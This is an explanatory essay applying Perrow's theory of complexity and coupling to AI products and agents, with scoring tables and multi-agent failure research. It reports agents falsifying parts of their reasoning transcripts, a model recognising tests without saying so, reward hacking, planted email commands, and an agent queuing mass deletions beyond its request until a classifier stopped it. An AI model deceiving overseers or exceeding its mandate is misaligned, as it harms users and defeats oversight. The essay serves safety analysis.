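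Hindsight also affects their ratings of HAL-9000, the ship's computer that murders crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They first gave it 2 out of 3 for its potential to escape human control. When they rescored it using only what the crew had believed beforehand, the rating fell to 0.

Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner can look linear to an experienced operator. They ask for scores from 1 to 5 but warn that dividing coupling into more than three levels is likely to be arbitrary. Their definition of coupling includes dense connections and feedback loops, which overlap with Perrow's definition of complexity. A slow system with many connections and plenty of slack could therefore be scored as tightly coupled. The questions about delay, attention and correction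 are more useful than the grids, because staff can answer them from records and drills.

### A scoring sheet for AI deployments

A scorer can turn each of Perrow's characteristics into a question about one deployment and pair it with an observation that answers it. The evidence supports no finer scale than low, middle and high. An assembly line is the low example for every complexity row, because a fault halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Air traffic control can be the middle example on both axes, because Perrow thought better organisation and technical fixes had reduced its complexity and coupling. The high examples are cases from Perrow's work. Where he gives no case for a characteristic, the example is a technology he placed at the high end of the chart.

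| Complexity | Question about the deployment | Observation that answers it | High example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Does the model handle unrelated material together? | List the outside documents that reach it alongside the company's instructions | Tanker with oil stored beside its pump room |
| Common-mode connections | How many functions fail if one model or account fails? | Disable it in a test and count them | Heat exchanger serving two chemical processes |
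| Interconnected subsystems | Can one function change data that another relies on? | Check which functions can write to shared databases | Nuclear plant |
| Limited substitutions | Would another model or employee do the job the same way? | Give both the same past cases and compare | Nuclear plant |
| Feedback loops | Does the model later read what it wrote? | Plant a false entry in a test and see whether it comes back | Chemical plant that returns waste heat to an earlier stage |
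| Interacting controls | Does changing one setting alter unrelated results? | Change one instruction and rerun old test cases | Chemical plant |
| Indirect information | Do staff see what happened, or only the model's account of it? | Compare its reports with payment and delivery records | Valve light at Three Mile Island |
| Limited understanding | Can staff predict what it will do in new cases? | Write down predictions before a test and count the misses | Chemical process that works for reasons nobody fully knows |

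For coupling, a university is the low example throughout.

| Coupling | Question about the deployment | Observation that answers it | High example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delays | How soon does an output take effect, and can it wait? | Check time stamps and any queue that holds actions | Steam generators that could boil dry in two or three minutes |
| Fixed sequences | Can staff pause, skip or reorder steps? | Stop a test task halfway and resume it differently | Continuous drug production |
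| One method only | Can the work continue without the model? | Switch it off in a drill and see what still gets done | Nuclear plant |
| Little slack | How much spare time, staff and capacity is there? | Read the staff rota and the backlog after a busy day | Torrey Canyon, racing to catch high water |
| Planned buffers only | Can the action be undone, and for how long? | Reverse test actions at longer and longer intervals until one fails | Dam |
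| Few substitutes | Who or what can take over, and how quickly? | Time an unannounced handover | Nuclear plant |

The shop's refund agent might pay customers within seconds, let staff reverse a payment until the end of the day, and have one employee who can take over within an hour. Its coupling would score high for delays and perhaps middle for buffers and substitutes. Holding refunds overnight would lower the delay score without changing the model. Whether an hour counts as quick depends on how fast the damage grows, so scorers should compare the time people need to respond with the time before serious harm.

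Perrow doesn't count an unplanned interaction as complex if it is visible. For example, a crane operator who sees the hook fail above a boiler knows what is about to happen. An interaction that designers intended can still be complex if it happens so rarely that people forget about it. An interaction with a backup model that nobody has switched on for months would qualify.

Two people should score the deployment separately, write down their evidence, and finish before either reads about incidents involving similar products. If they disagree about a row, the range of their scores is more informative than a compromise score. These precautions reduce hindsight bias, but nobody has tested whether high scores on these questions predict accidents.

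### Why the rows should not become one number

Adding all the rows into a single total would hide the difference between complexity and coupling. If low counts as 0, middle as 1 and high as 2, an idealised dam, with the lowest complexity and the tightest coupling, would total 12. An idealised university, with the opposite scores, would total 16, and a system in the middle on every row would total 14. The university would look the most dangerous of the three, although its loose coupling gives people the most time to recover.

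A separate total for each axis would still be misleading. Nobody knows how much each row should count, or whether the step from low to middle is as large as the step from middle to high. Some rows also overlap. A shop with no alternative to its model, for example, scores higher on both methods and substitutes. And one row can outweigh the others. An agent that can permanently delete a customer's records within a second is dangerous even if staff can perform its other tasks in any order. It is better to list the ratings for each axis without adding them up, and to mark the deployment on the chart as an area instead of a point.

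None of the rows measures catastrophic potential, which has to be assessed separately. Leveson and colleagues point out that a plant making toxic chemicals is inherently more dangerous than one making teddy bears, no matter how each is designed.

### Common scoring errors

Opacity is only one part of complexity, though people often treat them as the same. Nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its output, but that mainly affects the rows for limited understanding and indirect information. If the model reads one kind of document and passes a draft to one person, most of the other complexity rows stay low. Opacity does make hidden interactions harder to find once there are more connections.

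Speed is also easy to mistake for coupling. HAL-9000 can operate every part of its ship within milliseconds, yet Williams and Yampolskiy rate its coupling as high for life support, because pressures in different chambers can suddenly affect one another, and low for navigation, because the crew plans manoeuvres well in advance. A slow process can also be tightly coupled, as when the captain of the Torrey Canyon had to arrive in time for a tide.

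Size is a poor guide to either axis. Universities count as complex even though they have fewer components than most large organisations. In a later essay, Perrow compared two nineteenth-century American textile industries of similar size. New England's consisted of giant integrated mills, which were efficient but vulnerable to fires, floods and economic downturns. Philadelphia's consisted of small independent firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby.

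## How complex the interactions are in products built on foundation models

A manufacturer might use one foundation model for two jobs. Every night the model translates a batch of product manuals, one at a time, and a translator checks each manual before it goes online. During the day the same model runs an email assistant for office staff. The assistant reads their messages and can use six tools: the mailbox, the calendar, the address book, shared files, web search and the expenses system.

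The table scores both imaginary products on the eight complexity rows. The scores are based on the products' designs, so a company with real products should use test results instead.

| Complexity | Batch translation | Email assistant | Reason for the assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Low | High | Strangers' messages reach the model together with the employer's instructions |
| Common-mode connections | Low | High | Every function depends on the same model |
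| Interconnected subsystems | Low | High | An entry in the calendar or files affects later work elsewhere |
| Limited substitutions | Low | Middle | Staff can answer their own email, but another model would handle some messages differently |
| Feedback loops | Low | Middle | The model later reads its own messages and notes |
| Interacting controls | Middle | High | The provider, the employer and the user all adjust the same behaviour |
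| Indirect information | Low | Middle | Records show what the assistant did, but not why |
| Limited understanding | High | High | Nobody can fully explain how the model produces its output |

The products match only on limited understanding, because they share a model. All the differences come from what the manufacturer has connected to it.

### Emails that act as instructions

On the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, a steel wall separated an oil tank from the adjoining pump room. A language model receives the employer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of words, with no comparable barrier between them. Providers train their models to give instructions priority over documents, which makes confusion rarer, but the model still has to infer from the text which sentences are commands.

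Suppose a colleague forwards an old thread containing the line "please cancel Friday's site visit". A person would see from the date that it meant a Friday in March, but the assistant might cancel this week's visit. An outsider can exploit the same weakness by planting a command in a message. Perrow's theory concerns accidents, not attacks, but this weakness can also cause accidents when no attacker is involved.

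According to the extract from *Normal Accidents* (Charles Perrow, 1999), even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions: its environment, because it affects many parts at once. An email assistant continually takes in its environment as text, through the same channel as its instructions.

Feedback loops begin when the assistant saves a summary of a negotiation and consults it a week later. If the summary recorded a guess as a fact, later messages will repeat the error. The loop gets longer when the recipients also use assistants. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes "prompt infection", in which a command or bias in one model's output passes to another model that treats it as a valid instruction. Filtering messages at a single point then no longer contains the fault. The manufacturer's assistant gets only a middle score on this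 row because most of its correspondents are still people, who can query an odd message. The translation product has no loop unless the manufacturer feeds finished translations back in as examples.

### Settings that change one another

Four sets of controls act on the assistant: the provider's training, the employer's standing instructions, filters that block certain messages, and the user's own settings. The employer might require a legal notice on every quotation, with a filter that blocks any quotation without one. If a user then asks for shorter replies, the assistant might cut the notice, and quotations would stop reaching customers. The user would have no reason to connect the missing quotations with the length setting. The provider can also change how the other three sets of controls combine by retraining the model, even if nobody at the manufacturer has changed anything.

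HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*, an essay on Perrow, describes the 1994 crash of Aeroflot Flight 593, a deadly case of partly overlapping controls. A child's light pressure on the control yoke disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, which control an aircraft's roll. The autopilot kept managing the other controls, so the crew received contradictory cues while the aircraft slowly rolled beyond recovery.

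Adding another filter or monitor may not lower the complexity score. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced potential common-mode failures in reactors to complexity that designers had often added to prevent such failures. Bisconti and colleagues raise a similar problem with models that supervise other models. A supervisor built on the same kind of model can share the biases of the agents it checks, so both may miss the same mistake.

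### Finding out what a model is doing

Staff can see exactly which messages went out by checking the mail server's records, without asking the model, so indirect information scores middle instead of high. To learn why the model took an action, staff mostly depend on its written account, including any reasoning it wrote before acting.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

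An agent's account of its own reasoning can also be false. When the evaluation group METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning as part of its evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications.

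Even an AI assistant meant to help operators can give them a less direct view of the system. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which engineers use an AI agent to diagnose computer failures. The agent summarises the logs but leaves out the one odd detail that a veteran would have noticed. Experienced engineers learn to check its summaries against the system, but newer engineers, who have always had the agent, treat the summaries as the state of the system. Allspaw presents this as a plausible pattern, not a measurement, but it closely resembles the valve-light problem at Three Mile Island.

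Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, could provide a more direct gauge. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model together. One copy turns the numbers into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately.

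The researchers used this method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and other methods supported that finding. These descriptions are tied more closely to what they report than the valve light was, because a description unrelated to the internal activity would be useless for rebuilding it. But training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a readable one could still mislead.

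Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a simpler kind of gauge. The interpretability company built probes, which are small detectors for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. These probes detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task.

Such gauges need careful testing. Neuroscientists once showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis linked signals in its brain to social emotions. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing because their parameters are random.

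Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A manufacturer that rents a model usually cannot inspect its internal activity, so these monitors help the manufacturer's staff only if the provider passes on their warnings.

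### How much of a model anyone understands

Explaining a whole model is much harder than building a gauge for one kind of behaviour. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team has moved towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, agents and long chains of reasoning, all of which are common in products like the email assistant.

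Even very small neural networks are hard to understand. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained networks on simple algorithmic tasks and tried to understand them completely. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and failed. GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion.

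The researchers were using a strict standard of understanding, and others in the field are more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, the small units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Some of the evidence comes from image models. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but they could interpret 99% to 100% of them after ordinary improvements to the design.

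Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will be able to investigate failures much faster. That alone would not lower the assistant's score, because staff who know what each neuron does may still be unable to predict how the assistant will handle an unusual email, just as operators with a complete list of valves may not know which failures will combine.

Chemical plants have run for decades on processes that people only partly understand. After a catastrophic failure at one plant, an engineer there explained that the start-up procedure had relied on a false assumption. Operators were supposed to lower the fuel pressure and judge the result by the process temperature. But once there was more fuel than the air could burn, the excess passed through unburned and did not affect the temperature, so the procedure stopped working without warning. A model that has passed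 a thousand tests on ordinary emails may likewise fail on other emails, and limited understanding of the model makes it hard to know where to look for those failures.

### One unreliable part in a simple sequence

One objection is that an opaque model may be just one unreliable part in a simple sequence. Perrow treats interactive complexity as a characteristic of a system, not of a part or an operator. People also routinely use unpredictable parts safely. For example, we can't tell which light bulb will fail next, but we know the room will go dark when it does.

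The translation product fits this description. Suppose the model drops the word "not" from a warning about a drill, the translator misses it, and a customer gets hurt. People may never find out why the model dropped the word. But anyone could have foreseen each step that followed, so this is a component failure accident, which Perrow called a "discrete" accident in 1981. The manufacturer could make a repeat less likely by hiring a second translator, without learning anything about the model.

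The objection is therefore correct about batch translation and many other uses where a model does one job and a person checks the result. The translation product is close to a simple chain by Sammarco's count of independent paths.

The objection fails for the email assistant because it assumes that the unreliable part has a fixed place in the sequence and only a few ways to fail, like a relief valve that is attached to one pipe and can stick open or shut. The assistant can take any wrong action its tools allow, and a wrong action often looks like normal work. Designers also can't write down the expected order of events, because the opaque model chooses each tool as it goes along.

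Opacity makes a product interactively complex when failures in several places can combine inside the model without people being able to see it. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* explains that accidents in complex systems often happen when a controller's picture of a process differs from its real state, frequently because feedback is missing or poor. One example is a pilot who applies the wrong controls because they don't realise that the aircraft has stalled. The translator can correct a false picture by looking at the original manual, but the assistant's user may have only a summary written by the model that made the mistake.

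The cancelled site visit shows the difference. The assistant misreads the old thread and removes this week's visit from the calendar. It messages the contractor, but a filter holds the message because it contains a phone number. The assistant then tells the user that it has cancelled the visit and informed everyone. The contractor arrives to find a locked gate. If only the first error had occurred, the contractor would have received the message and could have queried it. The held message would have been harmless if the visit had still been on, and a more accurate summary would have prompted a phone call. The damage is trivial, but three small failures combined in a way nobody had planned for, as small failures did at Three Mile Island.

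Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, said that a single valve had failed, that the plant had planned ways to deal with it, and that the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow answered that several pieces of equipment had failed and that the company's own experts at the site had found the events mysterious. A software company could similarly blame the missed visit on one misread email and a careless user.

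To settle such disputes in advance, one can imagine replacing the model with a device that picks permitted actions at random. If staff can still list the possible consequences and say where they would catch them, the model's opacity does not make the product complex. The translation product passes this test because the device could only produce a bad manual, which would go to the translator. The email assistant fails because the device could send messages, change documents and submit expenses in any order.

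### Counting pairs of tools

The number of tools an assistant has gives a rough idea of how many interactions its designers have to consider. A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The manufacturer's assistant has six tools and therefore 15 pairs, while a version with 20 tools would have 190, over twelve times as many.

These totals are upper bounds, because some pairs may have no way to interact. If the assistant handles expenses in separate sessions that never include web pages or notes from other sessions, a web page cannot affect an expense claim. Other pairs interact as intended, such as when an emailed invitation becomes a calendar entry. If the Ohio course summary's rough figure of 90% linear interactions held here, one or two of the 15 pairs would be complex, and 19 of the 190. Nobody has checked whether the figure applies to AI products.

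The count is also a poor measure of complexity because it treats every pair alike, although one pair can interact in several ways and another in none. It leaves out interactions among three or more tools as well. Six tools form 20 possible groups of three, and 20 tools form 1,140. The failed site visit involved the mailbox, the calendar and a filter, and the count does not include the filter.

The list of pairs is more useful than the number of pairs, because staff can cross out the pairs with no route between the two tools and test the rest by planting a false entry in one tool and looking for its effects in the other. They could test 15 pairs in an afternoon, but 190 would take far longer, and the assistant might well have changed before they finished. The translation product has no tools, so it has no pairs to test.

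### Failures that appear only between models

A company that replaces one assistant with several agents adds interactions that no test of a single agent can reveal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers the easiest case, in which one organisation controls all the agents. In one example, a personnel agent processes a new employee while other agents arrange computer access and payroll. The paper concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own.

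They identify six ways for such a group to fail:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's errors spread to others and grow stronger |
| Communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them |
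| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues a sensible goal, and the group gets a poor result |

Conformity bias matters most in systems where agents check one another. If three agents agree that an invoice is genuine but two of them copied the first, the company has only one independent opinion. This false agreement is also harder to spot than a single agent's mistake because it looks like successful checking.

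*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* constructs two detailed scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system, to look for group failures. In the grid scenario, trading agents all move in the same direction, agents keep prices high without agreeing to, and prices move chaotically. In the welfare scenario, agents that exchange information about people end up ranking them, although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

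Experiments support at least part of this picture. Bisconti and colleagues cite market simulations in which separate agents, each well behaved on its own, settled on prices above the competitive level. They also cite JAILJUDGE, a benchmark for attempts to make models break their safety rules. These attempts succeeded at a different rate when several models acted as generator, critic and judge than in tests of a single model.

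They also propose measurements of their own, including the time an error takes to reach half of the agents in a group and the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs. The second would put a number on the row for indirect information. Bisconti and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave the experiments for later. Reid and colleagues likewise offer techniques for finding and analysing failures, but leave each organisation to assess how severe those failures are. A scorer can use these lists to decide what to test, but cannot get a particular product's failure rate from them.

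The price simulations also show a gap in Perrow's theory. His system accidents start with several failures, but an agent that follows its instructions and helps to raise prices has not failed, so the high prices would not be a system accident under his definition. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also come from working parts that interact in unsafe ways. The high prices still count towards the complexity score, because that axis depends on whether parts affect one another in unplanned ways, which they can do without failing.

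## How tightly AI agents are coupled to their tools

Most AI agents can wait, unlike a reactor, which keeps producing heat while its operators think. An agent works in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. Between rounds, the agent's side of the work is only stored text, which can usually sit for a weekend without harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that people can always roll back this internal state by cutting off the most recent text, but whether they can roll back the state of the outside world depends on which actions the agent has taken. How tightly an agent is coupled therefore depends mostly on its tools, and on whether anybody has arranged for it to pause before using them.

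### From an instruction to a deleted branch

Anthropic has published the rules for when Claude Code, its programming agent, may act. Programmers use version control software to keep earlier versions of a project and to develop separate changes on separate "branches". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

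In "auto mode", software checks many of the actions that users otherwise approve one by one. The same instruction would pass these points:

| Point | What could stop the agent | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The user asks for a plan and rejects it | Yes |
| Reading the list of branches | Nothing, though a detector adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions | No |
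| Editing files inside the project | Nothing, because people can review the edits in version control | No |
| Just before the deletion | A classifier, which is a second model, compares the command with the user's request | No |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer route, and must stop after three refusals in a row or 20 in total | Only after repeated refusals |
| While the command runs | The user notices and interrupts | Yes |
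| After the deletion | Somebody restores the branches from another copy | Yes |

The deletion might take a second, so an interruption would probably come too late. If the user hasn't asked for a plan, only the classifier can prevent the damage. It first applies a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then runs a slower check on anything the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision.

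In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In Perrow's terms, the classifier is a designed-in buffer that can prevent a bad action but doesn't give anyone more time to think. When no user is present, Anthropic ends the process after repeated refusals. This precaution has little downside because an agent can stop so easily.

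### Coupling scores for two agents

Most changes to a program go through a slower process than the branch deletions did. The agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the main version. The same model could power an agent that repairs an online shop during an outage by restarting servers and redirecting traffic. The table scores typical versions of both agents on Perrow's six coupling rows.

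| Coupling | Programming agent | Repair agent | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delays | Low | High | A pull request can wait for days, but the shop loses orders every minute |
| Fixed sequences | Low | Middle | Most edits can come in any order, but traffic has to move before a server restarts |
| One method only | Low | Middle | A programmer can write the change by hand, while engineers may be out of practice with manual repairs |
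| Little slack | Middle | High | Reviewers have a backlog, but the repair may depend on one engineer who is asleep |
| Planned buffers only | Low | High | Version control keeps old code as a matter of course, but live data survives only if somebody arranged a backup |
| Few substitutes | Low | Middle | A new engineer must first work out what the repair agent has already done |

The programming agent belongs near the university on Perrow's chart, and the repair agent near the corner with the nuclear plants. The programming agent would move up the chart if a company let it merge its own changes and release them to customers immediately.

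### Reliability and recovery

Suppose an agent's task takes 50 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent and any error spoils the task, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Now suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent corrects every error caught. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

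Checks also raise false alarms. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use by its staff. If all 50 steps went through it, about 18% of runs would have at least one harmless action blocked. An agent that can wait loses little, since it usually tries another way.

The calculation is only a baseline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a similar model, with a constant risk of failure for each minute of work. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

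Real agents can do worse or better than the baseline predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22% of long tasks, while the baseline predicted 33%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist with a wrong idea once they have formed one. But the average success rate for all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the same calculation would predict a fall to about 34%. Some agents evidently recover from mistakes, or find the later steps of a task easier.

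Agents seem to be poor at noticing their own mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured an average per-step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third, and found that agents rarely recovered after their first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks to one early mistake that nobody catches or reverses, rather than to more frequent mistakes. Task difficulty partly confounds these findings, because agents make more errors on harder tasks and those tasks are also harder to rescue.

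All these figures measure reliability, while coupling determines what happens to the runs that contain an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two with a simple model in which an agent makes errors at one rate, recovers from them at a rate *r*, and fails outright at a rate *b* if it hasn't yet recovered. The chance of recovering before failure is then *r*/(*r* + *b*). Tight coupling raises *b* because errors take effect faster. If an agent has a 10% chance of recovering at each step and a 1% chance of failing, it will recover from about 91% of its errors. If tighter coupling to its tools raises the chance of failing to 30%, it will recover from only 25%, even though it makes just as many mistakes and is equally good at spotting them.

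### Which actions people can undo

Recovery also depends on whether anybody can reverse the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state, the person or agent concerned must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. When an email is sent by mistake, a mailbox backup meets the first condition but not the last.

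A draft classification sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. About 62% of the tools change nothing, and 21.5% are in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in that class. When one author reviewed 150 of the draft labels with AI assistance, only about half of the new ratings matched, and most of the others were less reversible than the draft label.

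Agents use the harmless tools far more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged the actions with limited information about their effects. The two results are compatible, since an agent might read hundreds of files for every email it sends.

Restoring even a perfect backup can erase work done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added later work by somebody else, and then restored the saved copy, which removed both the agent's edit and the later work. A merging procedure removed only the agent's edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for somebody to resolve. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more legitimate work there is on top of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey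 of agents with lasting memory, reports that few systems support rollback, and even fewer can reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

### Damage before anyone intervenes

A rough measure of the damage from an agent's mistake is the rate of irreversible actions multiplied by the time people take to notice and stop them. Suppose an email assistant works from an outdated price list and sends two wrong quotations a minute. An employee notices the error after 20 minutes, and staff need another 10 to find the right account and disable it. By then the assistant has sent 60 wrong quotations.

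If the company held every message in an outbox for 15 minutes, and disabling the account cancelled any still waiting, only 30 quotations would be sent. A half-hour hold would stop all of them. But if the company relied on customers to complain, a hold would not help, because it would delay their complaints by the same amount. A faster model that sent 20 quotations a minute would send 600 in half an hour without a hold, even if it were no more likely to make the original mistake. Speed tightens the coupling here because it leaves people less time to respond, though it does not always do so.

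By Anthropic's figures, an ordinary agent that takes ten actions a minute, 0.8% of them irreversible, would take about 3.6 irreversible actions in 45 minutes. A hundred such agents would take 360. Most of those actions would be correct, but if all the agents shared a wrong assumption, someone would have to check all 360.

The formula assumes that all irreversible actions are equally harmful and come at a steady pace, but both assumptions fail when one command can affect thousands of machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, a quick response from an engineer would hardly have helped, because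 a handful of actions would have done most of the damage.

### Errors that pass between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can pass from one agent to the next before anyone reads it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. The models tested are now more than a year old.

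| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error growth in the records of the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent assigns work and checks it | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their answers | 17.2 | 37.0% |

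The figure of 17.2 for independent agents estimates, from the text they produced, how much extra work came from errors and poor coordination. It does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues compared the shares of tasks that failed, groups had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. The text-based measure did not significantly predict success after they accounted for other features of the groups.

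The independent agents are a strange case for Perrow's theory. They never exchange messages, so they are very loosely coupled to one another, yet their errors still reach the final answer because nobody compares the answers before the program joins them. A coordinator reduces this problem, but every agent then depends on the coordinator.

How well groups of agents performed depended heavily on whether the work had to be done in order. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions separately, a centralised group did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Dividing a fixed sequence of steps among agents meant they had more messages to exchange but could do little in parallel.

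*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a planted error through groups of agents. The error moved through a chain one agent at a time, but in a denser network an agent could receive it from several neighbours at once, which made the agent more likely to accept it. For example, if each of three neighbours independently has a 30% chance of passing the error on, the agent has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of picking it up. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a related danger, "strong coupling", in which very similar agents rely on one another and so spread bad behaviour faster.

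Designers can couple agents in a group more loosely. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested a system in which agents post findings to a shared store and nothing waits for a particular agent. When an agent that failed at every step was added to seven healthy ones, the group's score stayed at 19.4%. The failing agent posted nothing, so the test shows that the group can tolerate a silent member but not whether it can tolerate a convincing false finding.

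Recovery gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings in their 2026 framework, prepared for the Australian government. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents, as in an insurer's internal claims process. In the second, several organisations share a marketplace with agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Each organisation has less control in each successive setting. An insurer can stop its own agents and restore its own records, but it can't make a supplier's agent cancel an order. This doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that whoever needs to undo an action can do so without help. Reid and colleagues analyse possible failures but don't measure how often they occur.

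### Whether coupling has tightened since 2023

Coupling has tightened since 2023, mainly because models can now act directly in many places where a person used to transfer their output by hand. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that year that AI models were not tightly coupled. At the time, a programmer who wanted to use a chatbot's code usually had to copy it, run it and look at the result, which left plenty of chances to stop. Products now let agents work through a queue of tasks or start on a schedule. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the most automated arrangement as "management by exception", in which a person steps in only when something fails.

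Anthropic's measurements cover a much shorter period. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so most users were still giving the agent small jobs and looking at the results.

New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They appear to supervise the work as it happens instead of approving each action in advance. This is reasonable for file edits but works poorly for actions that finish before anyone can interrupt them.

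Agents outside Claude Code showed a similar pattern. A person seemed to be involved in some way in about 73% of actions overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. People were least involved in the work that was hardest to follow, the combination Perrow warned about.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team customers. The approvals it replaced had been providing very little human control. Users accepted 97% of requests to carry out a single action, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of sessions already started with the requests switched off.

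Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the decline fits what happened with Patriot batteries in Iraq, where operators approved mistaken requests out of habit.

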